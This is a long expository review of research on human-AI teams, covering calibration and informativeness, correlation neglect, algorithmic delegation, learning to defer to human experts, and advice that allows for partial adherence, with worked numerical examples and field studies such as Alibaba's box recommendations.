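The statistician David Blackwell gave a stricter definition of informativeness. One calibrated output is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can produce the second. Anyone who makes the best use of each output then does at least as well with the first. In the accept-or-solve example, a Model 3 might have 90% confidence in 80 cases and 50% in 20. Mixing the 20 uncertain cases with 20 of the confident ones so that nobody can tell them apart gives 40 answers that are right 70% of the time, as with Model 1. Both models are 82% accurate, but team utility is 0.74 with Model 3 and 0.68 with Model 1.

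Models 1 and 2 cannot be ranked in this way. Model 1 is better for someone who has to use every answer, but Model 2 is better for someone who can solve the uncertain cases at a penalty of half a point. The person in that example is perfectly rational and does better with either model than working alone, which earns 0.5. The more accurate model is still the worse adviser because effort lowers the score and Model 1 requires more of it.

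This conflict also depends on limits to what the designer can build. Given the same data, a model that gave the true probability in every case would be at least as informative as any other, so the designer would have no reason to give up accuracy for a user who reads probabilities perfectly. Bansal and colleagues therefore expect the trade-off when a model is too simple to fit every case well. More powerful models should reduce this problem, but they would not remove the doctor's difficulty with the 40% and 60% estimates, which comes from how people read the numbers.

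### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining advice with one's own judgement is hardest when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor and a machine assess the same X-ray, and both estimate an 80% chance of disease. If the machine's estimate reflects nothing the doctor missed, the chance is still 80%. A doctor who started from even odds and treats the two estimates as independent will multiply 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, get odds of 16 to 1, and put the chance at 94%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues cite experiments that found it in financial decisions and in radiologists working with AI.

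In their model, the person estimates an unknown quantity, and each source of information has a precision, which is the inverse of its error variance. The prior has precision τ₀, the person's own evidence τ_H and the machine's τ_A. The overlap ω is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2ωτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

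The first term is the error if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1, the person alone has an error of 0.500. The formulas then give these results, where lower is better:

| Machine's precision | Overlap | Machine alone | Perfect combiner | Person who ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.909 | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.769 | 0.492 | 0.514 |
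| 1.0 | 70% | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| 1.4 | 70% | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.556 | 0.395 | 0.398 |

The perfect combiner gains from every machine, as the theorem requires. The person who ignores overlap would be better off without either of the first two machines. The second is more accurate than the first but does more harm, because people give a more accurate machine more weight, and here most of that weight goes to evidence they have already counted.

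The machine in the last row is less accurate than the two above it but a much better adviser, because 80% of its evidence is new to the person. Even someone who combined its advice with their own judgement perfectly would choose it. Its lead grows when the person ignores overlap, because the loss from that mistake is only 0.003 with this machine, compared with 0.030 with the machine of precision 1.0.

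Amin and colleagues derive general limits from the same formula. If less than half of the machine's evidence overlaps with the person's, any machine helps, however weak. Above half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2ω − 1), which is 0.8 at 70% overlap. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve, as long as they keep drawing on the same kind of sources. If so, better models alone would not remove the double counting.

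Software can make the same mistake. A popular formula for combining a person's answer with a model's probabilities assumes that the person's answers and the model's output are independent once the truth is known. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible one, and that the combined estimate becomes increasingly miscalibrated.

Designers could reduce double counting by showing people which parts of the machine's evidence are new to them. Amin and colleagues also suggest training the machine to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Both require some measure of what people know, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work.

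## What should a machine be good at when work is split between it and a person?

When a driver switches on an autopilot, or a traveller lets a software agent book a flight, nobody reviews each choice the machine makes. Every case belongs either to the person or to the machine, so mistakes that the machine would have made on the person's cases do no harm. A designer can therefore let the machine get worse at work that people will keep for themselves, if this makes it better at the rest. (Dividing the work was also linked to more synergy in the 2026 meta-analysis, though only tentatively.)

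### What each of them can see

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* models delegation between a person and a machine that each have only part of the information about a case. For example, a traveller knows how urgent a trip is but not how fares will change, while a booking agent may have information about future fares but not about the trip's urgency. Cases that the person cannot tell apart form a human category, and cases that the machine cannot tell apart form a machine category.

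The model has four steps:

1. A designer decides what the machine will do in each machine category.
2. A case arrives, and the person sees which human category it belongs to.
3. The person hands the case over if the machine's average loss in that category is lower than their own.
4. Whoever has the case chooses a number, such as the highest price worth paying, knowing only their own category.

The loss is the squared difference between the chosen number and the correct one. If several cases look the same and are equally likely, the best choice is the average of their correct numbers. The expected loss is then the variance of those numbers.

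### A four-by-four example

The paper's main example is a table of 16 equally likely cases. The person sees only the row and the machine sees only the column. Each cell gives the correct number for that case.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D | Person's choice | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
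| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |

In row 1 the person chooses the average, 12, and is off by 4, 12, 28 or 12. The squares of these errors average 272. Row 3 is easy, because the correct number is always 40. Over all four rows, the person working alone has an average loss of 204.

The machine that performs best alone chooses the average of each column. In column A that is (8 + 0 + 40 + 8) / 4 = 14. The machine that performs best in the team leaves row 3 out of the averages, so in column A it chooses (8 + 0 + 8) / 3 = 5.33.

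| | Standalone optimum | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in columns A, B, C, D | 14, 12, 40, 10 | 5.33, 2.67, 40, 0 |
| Loss in row 1 | 70 | 3.56 |
| Loss in row 2 | 78 | 14.22 |
| Loss in row 3 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Loss in row 4 | 70 | 3.56 |
| Average loss, machine alone | 202 | 268 |
| Average loss, team | 54.5 | 5.33 |

With either machine, the person keeps row 3 and hands over the rest. The machine that is optimal alone chooses much too high in columns A, B and D because it allows for row 3, which it never receives. Giving up row 3 raises the machine's loss by about 66 when it works alone, but lowers the team's loss by about 49.

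The machine can't see rows, but it only has to act when the person hands over a case, and the person never hands over row 3. The machine can therefore rule out row 3 for any case it receives, and the joint optimum makes use of this.

### Choosing which categories the machine keeps

The same approach works in general. The designer picks a set of human categories for the machine to keep, and fits the machine to those alone. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* proves that the best such set gives the joint optimum, and that people will then hand over exactly the categories in it. The quantity to minimise is the sum of

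- the variance within each row left to the person, and
- the variance within each column, counting only the rows that the machine keeps,

each weighted by how often those cases occur. So the person should keep rows in which the right answer hardly varies, and the machine should keep rows that resemble each other.

Finding the best set can be very hard. Four rows allow only 16 sets, but a person who sees six yes-or-no features has 64 categories, which allow about 18 quintillion sets. The designer can't judge the rows one at a time, because whether a row suits the machine depends on which other rows the machine keeps. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard by linking it to the well-known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

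The problem is much easier when the correct number is the sum of two parts that vary independently, one depending on what the person sees and the other on what the machine sees. The person's loss is then the same in every row, so the designer only has to find rows where the part that depends on what the person sees is similar. If the rows are equally common, the designer can sort them by that part and check only unbroken runs of rows. There are 2,080 such runs for 64 rows. The problem is also tractable if the person or the machine sees only a few features that the other does not.

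"Tractable" here means that computing time grows moderately with the number of distinct cases. That number doubles with each added yes-or-no feature and exceeds a trillion at 40 features, so even tractable problems can be too large to solve in practice.

### Redesigning from observed use

A designer who can't calculate the joint optimum could release a general-purpose machine, see which categories people use it for, refit it to those, and repeat. In the four-by-four example this works immediately, because people never hand over row 3. The team's loss never rises between rounds, so the process eventually settles, but a smaller example shows that it can settle on a machine that doesn't minimize that loss.

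| | Column A | Column B | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 22 | 121 |

The standalone optimum chooses 0 and 16, which gives a loss of 18 in both rows. The person would do worse in either row, so they hand over both, and the designer sees no reason to change the machine. Yet a machine fitted only to row 2 would choose 0 and 22 and have no loss there. Its loss in row 1 would be 72, so the person would keep that row, with a loss of 25. The team's average loss would fall from 18 to 12.5. The designer can't learn this from records of use, which show people handing over row 1 but not that the team would gain if they kept it and the machine were fitted to row 2.

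The simulations used 1,000 random problems for each combination of features, and the correct number was always a weighted sum of all the features. Redesign reached the joint optimum in 39% of problems when the person and the machine saw one feature each, and in 52% when they saw six each. It did best when the machine saw six features and the person one (86%), and worst when the person saw six and the machine one (26%). As the number of features grew, the team's loss usually came close to the best possible, so many failures were near misses. However, weighted sums belong to the easy class, where a designer can find the optimum directly, so the simulations don't show how well redesign works on the hard problems, where designers would need it most.

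A company may also want people to use its machine as much as possible, which is a different goal. Suppose row 2 in the small example contained −20 and 30. The best machine for the team would specialise in row 2, and the team's loss would again be 12.5. To get people to hand over both rows, the machine would have to be good enough at row 1, and the team's loss would then be at least 125. That is worse than the loss of 100 from using the standalone optimum for everything. The paper proves that the damage from maximising use has no upper limit.

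### When the machine decides who answers

In deferral, the machine chooses which cases to hand to the person. An older method, rejection learning, gives a model a fixed penalty for each case it hands over, whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own decision, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model has low confidence on a rare, unpigmented type of melanoma. Rejection learning would hand these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer.

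If only errors count, the loss to minimise is

L(h, r) = P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y)

Here x is the machine's input, y is the correct answer, h is the classifier and m is the person's answer. The hand-over rule r is 0 if the machine keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the person. The formula adds up the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the others. Designers can also add a penalty for each case handed over.

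Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if the classifier can take any form, the most accurate one is also the best for the team. The best hand-over rule passes a case on when the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Here the machine decides which cases to hand over using only what it already sees, so keeping a case gives it no new information. In the four-by-four example, the person decided using knowledge the machine lacked, so the hand-over itself gave the machine new information. This is why the most accurate machine was a poor delegate in that example, even though its choices were unrestricted.

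When a model can defer cases to a person, the conflict between how well it performs alone and how well the two perform together comes from limits on the model or its training data. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients at a clinic are routine and 40 are unusual, and the model is too simple to fit both groups well. The doctor is always right about routine patients and right about half of the unusual ones.

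| | Model trained alone | Model trained for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 routine patients | 54 | 33 |
| Right on the 40 unusual patients | 24 | 38 |
| Accuracy alone | 78% | 71% |
| Team accuracy, with the doctor taking routine patients | 84% | 98% |

With either model, the best hand-over rule sends routine patients to the doctor and leaves the unusual ones to the machine. With this rule, the model trained alone reaches 84%. No rule can recover any of the missing 14 points, because that model fits the routine patients, whom the doctor will see anyway.

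### Training the model and the hand-over rule together

*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision-making, distinguishes staged learning from joint learning. Staged learning trains the classifier first and then the hand-over rule, while joint learning trains both at once. Joint learning can find the better model in the clinic example, but it is harder to do because the error count, like team utility, has flat stretches that can stall training.

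Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "pass" as one more possible answer. The model gives a probability to each diagnosis, for example, and to passing. Its training loss on a case is

−log p(correct answer) − [m = y] · log p(pass)

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. If the person was wrong, this is the usual loss for training a classifier. If the person was right, the model also gets credit for passing, and the loss is lowest when it gives 50% to the correct answer and 50% to passing. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best classifier and the best hand-over rule.

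A simple model may still waste capacity on cases that the person can handle, because training still rewards it for answering them correctly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore scale down this reward by a weight α. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups, where the simulated expert was good at one of them, joint training with α = 0 beat staged training by 6.4 percentage points on average. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched staged training.

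*Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that it is computationally hard to find a classifier and a rule for handing cases to a person that work well together, even when both are straight-line boundaries. It also proves that earlier methods can fail, and offers an exact but slower algorithm and a new training loss. So deferral, like delegation, has no method that is both fast and reliable on every problem.

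### How much does joint training gain?

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compared staged and joint training on two real tasks. The first was sorting galaxies into five classes, using 14,000 examples from the volunteer project Galaxy Zoo. The second was finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had judged under time pressure. The system could look up a person's recorded answer for a penalty of between 0 and 0.2, compared with a penalty of 1 for a wrong decision.

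The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss, including fees, for models that estimate whether an answer is worth its fee.

| Task and model | Average reduction in loss | Range across fees |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies, two layers of 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Cancer, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Cancer, two layers of 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
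| Cancer, two layers of 50 units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

The simplest models gained most, as the theory predicts. Joint training also helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, raising the average gain for the largest cancer model from 0.03% to 1.7%, presumably because it mattered more which kind of error the model made. The galaxy results are statistically significant, but many of the differences on the cancer task could be due to chance.

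Joint training changed which cases the models got right. On one class of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors than the staged model alone, but fewer when it could get a person's input. On the cancer task, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. Joint training cut the model's error rate in this group from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always got right. The group has only about 13 slides, so the improvement is roughly four fewer errors.

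A better joint score can also come from using the person more. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on everyday pictures. They simulated the person using answers from online workers, who were right 95.2% of the time. Joint training gave a team accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for staged training. But the jointly trained system passed 48% of the pictures to the person, while the staged one passed 21%. The extra 1.2 points took more than twice as much human work, which the training loss didn't include.

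A team can also be less fair than either of its members. In the same paper's test on offensive tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. For a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups, the difference was 3 points. The team produced by staged training had a difference of 44.9 points, and joint training did not clearly reduce it.

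### When staged training is enough

Joint training should matter less as models become more flexible. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. For a straight line in a plane, d is 3. They prove that, on the least favourable data and with well-chosen types of model, the extra error rate from staged training lies between

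1 / (d_classifier + 1) and d_rule / d_classifier

If the classifier has a dimension of 1,000 and the hand-over rule has a dimension of 10, staged training loses at most one percentage point, and on some problem it loses at least 0.1 points. If both are straight lines, it loses at least 25 points on some problem. A flexible classifier still needs a person for cases where the person knows more, but it may not need to learn about that person during its own training.

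The available data can also favour staged training. Joint training needs a person's answer to every example it learns from, whereas staged training can fit the classifier to all the ordinary labelled data and use the person's answers only for the hand-over rule. But Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training did much better, 70.1% against 62.3%, when there were only 2,000 examples and all of them came with the simulated expert's answer. They attribute this to their method training one network instead of two. A small dataset is therefore a reason to avoid joint training only if the person's answers are much scarcer than the correct ones.

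In practice, expert labels are often scarce. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that chooses among experts without training a hand-over rule. The method used 1,500 expert-labelled images, and a standard learned system needed between 11,000 and 26,000 to beat it reliably, depending partly on whether that system had been pre-trained. Few hospitals could ask each radiologist to label that many images.

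### Learning to defer in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on teams of several experts extends the idea of treating "pass" as an answer, usually by having one model divide probability among all possible answers and experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) shows that this can distort training. For instance, the model may send almost all cases to a few experts and never learn when to consult a rare specialist. The paper's alternative separates the updates for answers and experts. In the paper's tests, it was the only method that stayed stable as experts were added, kept rare specialists in use and beat a classifier working alone on every real dataset.

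Most systems use an expert's answer unchanged, but an appraiser who always values houses 10% too high is still useful to a system that corrects for this. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that learn such corrections. Corrections don't always help, however. Wilder and colleagues found that one type of model did better when it accepted people's answers than when it revised them, perhaps because revising them meant learning more from limited data.

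Researchers have also begun to drop the assumption that the experts are known in advance. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that most earlier systems are designed to work with the same person as in training, and proposes learning a new expert's habits from a few examples. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the available experts change while the system is running. Its test divided online workers' answers into three groups and added errors so that each group was accurate on only some kinds of picture. The system learned to send pictures to suitable groups, but the test, like most in this literature, used simulated experts built from recorded answers, which can't react to the work they receive.

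### Do people know where the machine is better?

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* assumes that people know, for each category, whether they or the machine has the lower average loss. It suggests that users could learn this from experience or from each other, but doesn't test whether they do. They may not, since most players of Stall Catchers misjudged which errors their assistant made.

In the four-by-four example, suppose a person mistakenly hands over some of the cases in row 3, where the joint optimum has a loss of 1,049. If they hand over more than about 43% of these cases, the team does better with the standalone optimum. If they hand over every case in all four rows, the average loss is 268 with the joint optimum and 202 with the standalone optimum. Keeping too many cases reduces the benefit of either machine, but the joint optimum remains at least as good as the standalone optimum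 because it is better in every row that the person should hand over.

A specialised machine suits people who know its speciality or are reluctant to delegate, while a general one is safer for people who trust machines too readily. Designers could include these tendencies in the model, but the paper's results may not hold for that version.

### People whose skill changes during the day

Deferral spares people the decision about when to hand over, but the machine then has to know how good the person is. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, argue that this is a moving target. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. (Some of the drop could reflect greater caution instead of fatigue, since specificity doesn't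 count missed cancers.)

Their system estimates the person's current accuracy from the time and recent results, and handles more cases itself when the person is doing badly. They tested it on picture labelling with three simulated people, whose accuracy rose and fell as it had for three real workers. Team accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

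Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all recent results from the system lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain from a simple timetable, as long as its radiologists tire in predictable ways. Recent results matter more on unusual days, but the system receives a person's results only on the cases it passes on. If it stops passing cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no results that would show when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor their staff.

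### People who react to the cases they receive

The hand-over rule can change how well people work. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxies that a deferral system had handed over into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, while in the other groups 90% of the galaxies were of one kind. Nobody was told the mix or which answers were right.

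People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. An exploratory analysis suggests that long runs of the same answer made people suspicious and led them to wrongly switch to the other. Students are known to do the same in multiple-choice tests.

Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones. The mix had no significant main effect in the statistical test, probably because the test weights both kinds of galaxy equally, so better results on the rare kind offset worse results on the common one. The ten-point drop is the relevant figure for someone who has to work through all the galaxies.

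Whether deferral gives people such an uneven mix of cases depends on the task. When the researchers trained systems on artificially unbalanced galaxy data, up to 91% of the cases passed on were of one kind. In the chest X-ray data, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, and systems that passed on a tenth of all images passed on 38% to 48% of those showing one. If the condition was equally rare in the test images, it appeared in roughly 12% to 15% of the images the radiologist received, so deferral made the mix more even. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be unusual, which is easy to do, but they did not test this.

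Deferral can also benefit people. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases an AI had passed to them than when they worked on randomly chosen ones.

### People who are short of time

A fixed fee per question, as in the study of galaxies and cancer slides, is the same for the person's first case of the day and the hundredth, but one more case causes more delay when the person is busier. Suppose an expert can handle ten cases an hour. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where cases arrive at random, a case takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to answer if eight arrive per hour. If the machine passes on 19% more cases, or 9.5 per hour, the average time rises fourfold to two hours.

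*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is among the papers that now account for congested experts. Congestion affects both when the machine should defer and what it should be good at. If a doctor has time to spare, the best model may be one that ignores everything the doctor does well. If the doctor is fully booked, the machine has to answer some of those cases too, and a model trained to ignore them will answer them badly. In the clinic example, suppose the doctor can see only 20 of the 60 routine patients. The model trained alone is right on 90% of the other 40 and the model trained for the team on 55%, so the team gets 80% of all patients right with either model. If the doctor has time for fewer than 20, the team does better with the model trained alone.

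## Why can optimal advice that is only partly followed do harm?

When people and machines divide up cases, either a person or a machine decides each one. Many jobs can't be split this way because one decision affects the next. A doctor may start a patient on a new drug because an algorithm recommends it, then return to old dosing habits a week later. The result can be worse than following either the algorithm's full plan or the old routine. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows when this happens and what the algorithm should recommend instead.

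The analysis uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of a chain of decisions. At each step the situation is in some state, such as a patient's condition. The person chooses an action and receives a reward, and the situation moves to its next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 if it comes one step from now and 0.25 if two steps from now. A policy's return is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

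The person has an old policy, π_base, and the algorithm recommends another, π_alg. In each state, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they have always done. The combination is the effective policy:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

### A plan that needs 95% adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has five states. The person starts in state 1, moves to state 2 or 3, then moves to state 4 or 5 and stays there permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step, state 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, and the other states give no reward. The discount factor is 0.5.

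| | From state 1, go to | From state 2, go to | From state 3, go to | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Optimal plan | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.55 |

Old practice reaches state 4 after two steps and earns 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.50. The optimal plan gets there just as quickly and collects 0.1 on the way, which is worth 0.05 after discounting. The old habit for state 2 leads to state 5, which gives no reward, but it did no harm because the person never went to state 2. In medicine, state 2 could be a new treatment that doctors have no experience managing.

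Someone who follows the plan only some of the time can take any of four routes:

| First step | Second step | Route | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | 1, 2, 4 | θ² | 0.55 |
| Plan | Habit | 1, 2, 5 | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Habit | Plan | 1, 3, 5 | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Habit | Habit | 1, 3, 4 | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

Multiplying each return by its probability and adding up gives

return = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

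The return is 0.275 at 50% adherence and 0.455 at 90%, both below the 0.50 the person earned before using the algorithm. The second term is negative for every θ between 0 and 0.95, so the plan is worthwhile only if the person follows more than 95% of its recommendations.

Part of this damage comes from the plan's bad instruction for state 3, which has no effect on the return if the person always follows the plan, because they never reach that state. Standard solving methods find the best action in every state, so they would normally send the person from state 3 to state 4. With that correction, the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9). The corrected plan returns 0.40 at 50% adherence and breaks even at 90%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the break-even points for both plans, which differ only in this instruction.

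### How large the loss can be

The paper proves that the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, and any amount M, there is a problem in which recommending the optimal plan leaves the person at least M worse off than they were under the old practice.

The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1, so that the distant future matters more. At 0.99, old practice returns 98.0 and the optimal plan 98.1. If the person follows even the corrected plan only 90% of the time, the return falls to 89.3. The plan risks a permanent loss for a single payment of 0.1, and it now breaks even only at 99.9% adherence. (A chess program can do something similar to a human partner, by steering into a position that only the program knows how to play.)

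The absolute loss in this example has no upper limit, but as a share of the total it settles at about 9% as the discount factor approaches 1.

Two simulations with more realistic settings suggest that the person's habits matter as much as their adherence. The first is about when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. If the person's habit is never to repair it, the standard optimal advice can earn up to 13.3% less than the best advice for their adherence level. If their habit is to repair it once it breaks, the largest shortfall is 4.0%. In the second, about drug doses, the largest shortfall is 6.5% for a doctor who habitually prescribes low doses, 1.0% for one who prescribes medium doses and almost nothing for one who prescribes high doses. These shortfalls are relative to the best advice for that adherence level, so the standard advice may still have been better than none.

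The problem disappears if one decision has no effect on the next, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. In this model, the best advice is then the same however often the person follows it. Someone who ignores good advice still loses its benefit, but can't be left partway through a plan.

### Advice that allows for lapses

Finding better advice is no harder than solving the original problem. The designer assumes that the person takes the recommended action with probability θ and their usual action with probability 1 − θ. Using these probabilities to average the two actions' rewards and chances of reaching each state gives a modified problem that any standard method can solve.

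The values in the five-state example can be worked out backwards from the end. With a discount factor of 0.5, arriving in state 4 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and arriving in state 5 is worth nothing. Arriving in state 3 is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, because habit and good advice both lead to state 4. Arriving in state 2 is worth 0.1 + θ × 0.5 × 2, or 0.1 + θ, because the person goes on to state 4 only if they follow the advice. The algorithm should therefore recommend state 2 if θ is above 0.9. Below that, the best advice is to carry on as before.

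Advice designed like this never does worse than old practice, because old practice is always one of the options. It is also the best choice for a designer who wants to guard against people ignoring advice at the worst moments, as long as they follow each recommendation with at least probability θ. If the designer knows only the range in which adherence lies, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee.

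These results assume that the designer knows the person's habits, at least roughly. Adherence is also hard to measure, because when advice and habit agree, nobody can tell which one the person followed. And it may change as people see more recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave this change out of their model because they expect it would make the calculation intractable.

### When a mixture beats both

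Partial adherence can also help. Suppose state 5 gives a reward of 2 at every step instead of nothing. Old practice is now correct in state 2, and the original plan is correct in state 3, but neither policy ever reaches the state where it is correct. Someone who mixes them equally earns 0.775, compared with 0.50 from old practice and 0.55 from the plan. Any adherence level between 5% and 100% does better than both.

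This is a lucky combination of two flawed policies. The best plan, which goes from state 1 to 2 to 5, would return 1.05. If either the advice or the habit were already optimal, no mixture could beat it. This is because people in this model know nothing that the algorithm doesn't, although real workers often do.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Warehouse software at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it to minimise empty space. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had better information. For example, the software did not account for some goods being foldable or squashable, so workers could use a smaller box. In other cases the instructions were too complicated, and workers were unable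 or unwilling to follow them exactly.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the software to prescribe a larger box for those orders from the start. In 2018 they tested the change in a two-week randomised experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box fell by 19.3%, from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

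The new recommendations are worse by the software's original standard, because larger boxes hold more empty space. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) says they may raise material costs, but reports that fewer packing delays save more. The change made the software's own recommendations worse but improved the joint result with workers, in a working business instead of a simulation.

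The time saved is better evidence that the change helped than the fall in switching is. A worker who has a larger box has less reason to look for an even larger one, so switching would probably fall even if the change helped nobody. The predictions were also fairly rough. Under the old instructions, workers did not move to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so many of these probably got a bigger box than they needed. Since both results cover only targeted packages, the saving across all packages must be smaller.

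### Merchants who overruled the software

At a car parts retailer, software recommended which products to remove from which stores. Merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could overrule it and did so 71% of the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured the effect on profits. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

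But the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. In most versions of the analysis, their advantage on a growing product was about two and a half times the software's advantage on a declining one. A ban on all overrides would have raised average profits, but it would also have prevented the merchants from overriding the software on growing products, where they were most useful.

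Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants know more than the software when a product has little sales history. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved on the model's forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they responded to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

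### Why people deviate

A retailer that only counts overrides can't tell which of these things is happening. Yet the right response depends on the reason.

If people override the advice because they have information the algorithm lacks, their overrides are useful. The designer can try to collect that information, for instance by recording which goods fold, but should otherwise leave people free to act on it, because pressing them to comply would lose its benefit.

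People may understand an algorithm's advice and still reject it because their goals differ from its objective. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who received price recommendations. The managers seemed, from their decisions, to pay more attention to stock and sales than to revenue, so the researchers tried two ways of making revenue more visible. More accurate recommendations would not help, because the managers aren't objecting to their accuracy. The employer has to change what people pay attention to or are rewarded for, or else include the managers' goal in the algorithm's objective.

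Effort is a third reason. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Ibanez and colleagues of doctors who rearranged their task lists to group similar cases together. This saved them the strain of switching between tasks, but may have made them less productive in the long run. Simpler advice can help, as the larger boxes did. Bastani and colleagues take another approach, working out small "tips" that improve on people's current practice instead of replacing it.

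Algorithm aversion is a general preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey first documented in 2015. Their later experiments found that letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduces it. But aversion is not universal. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in a distribution warehouse in which workers were 17.9% more productive when they believed that an algorithm rather than a manager had set their workload. The experiment included just 50 workers, and taking orders from an algorithm is different from letting it overrule one's own judgement, so the result is only a reason not to assume aversion.

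People who seem averse to a machine's advice may also just lack feedback on it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. The doctor learns the truth only about patients who have the biopsy. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor declines, nobody finds out whether the recommendation was right. Even a rational doctor may therefore never learn how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it. Reassurance would do little for this doctor, but following up a sample of the declined cases could show how often the machine was right.

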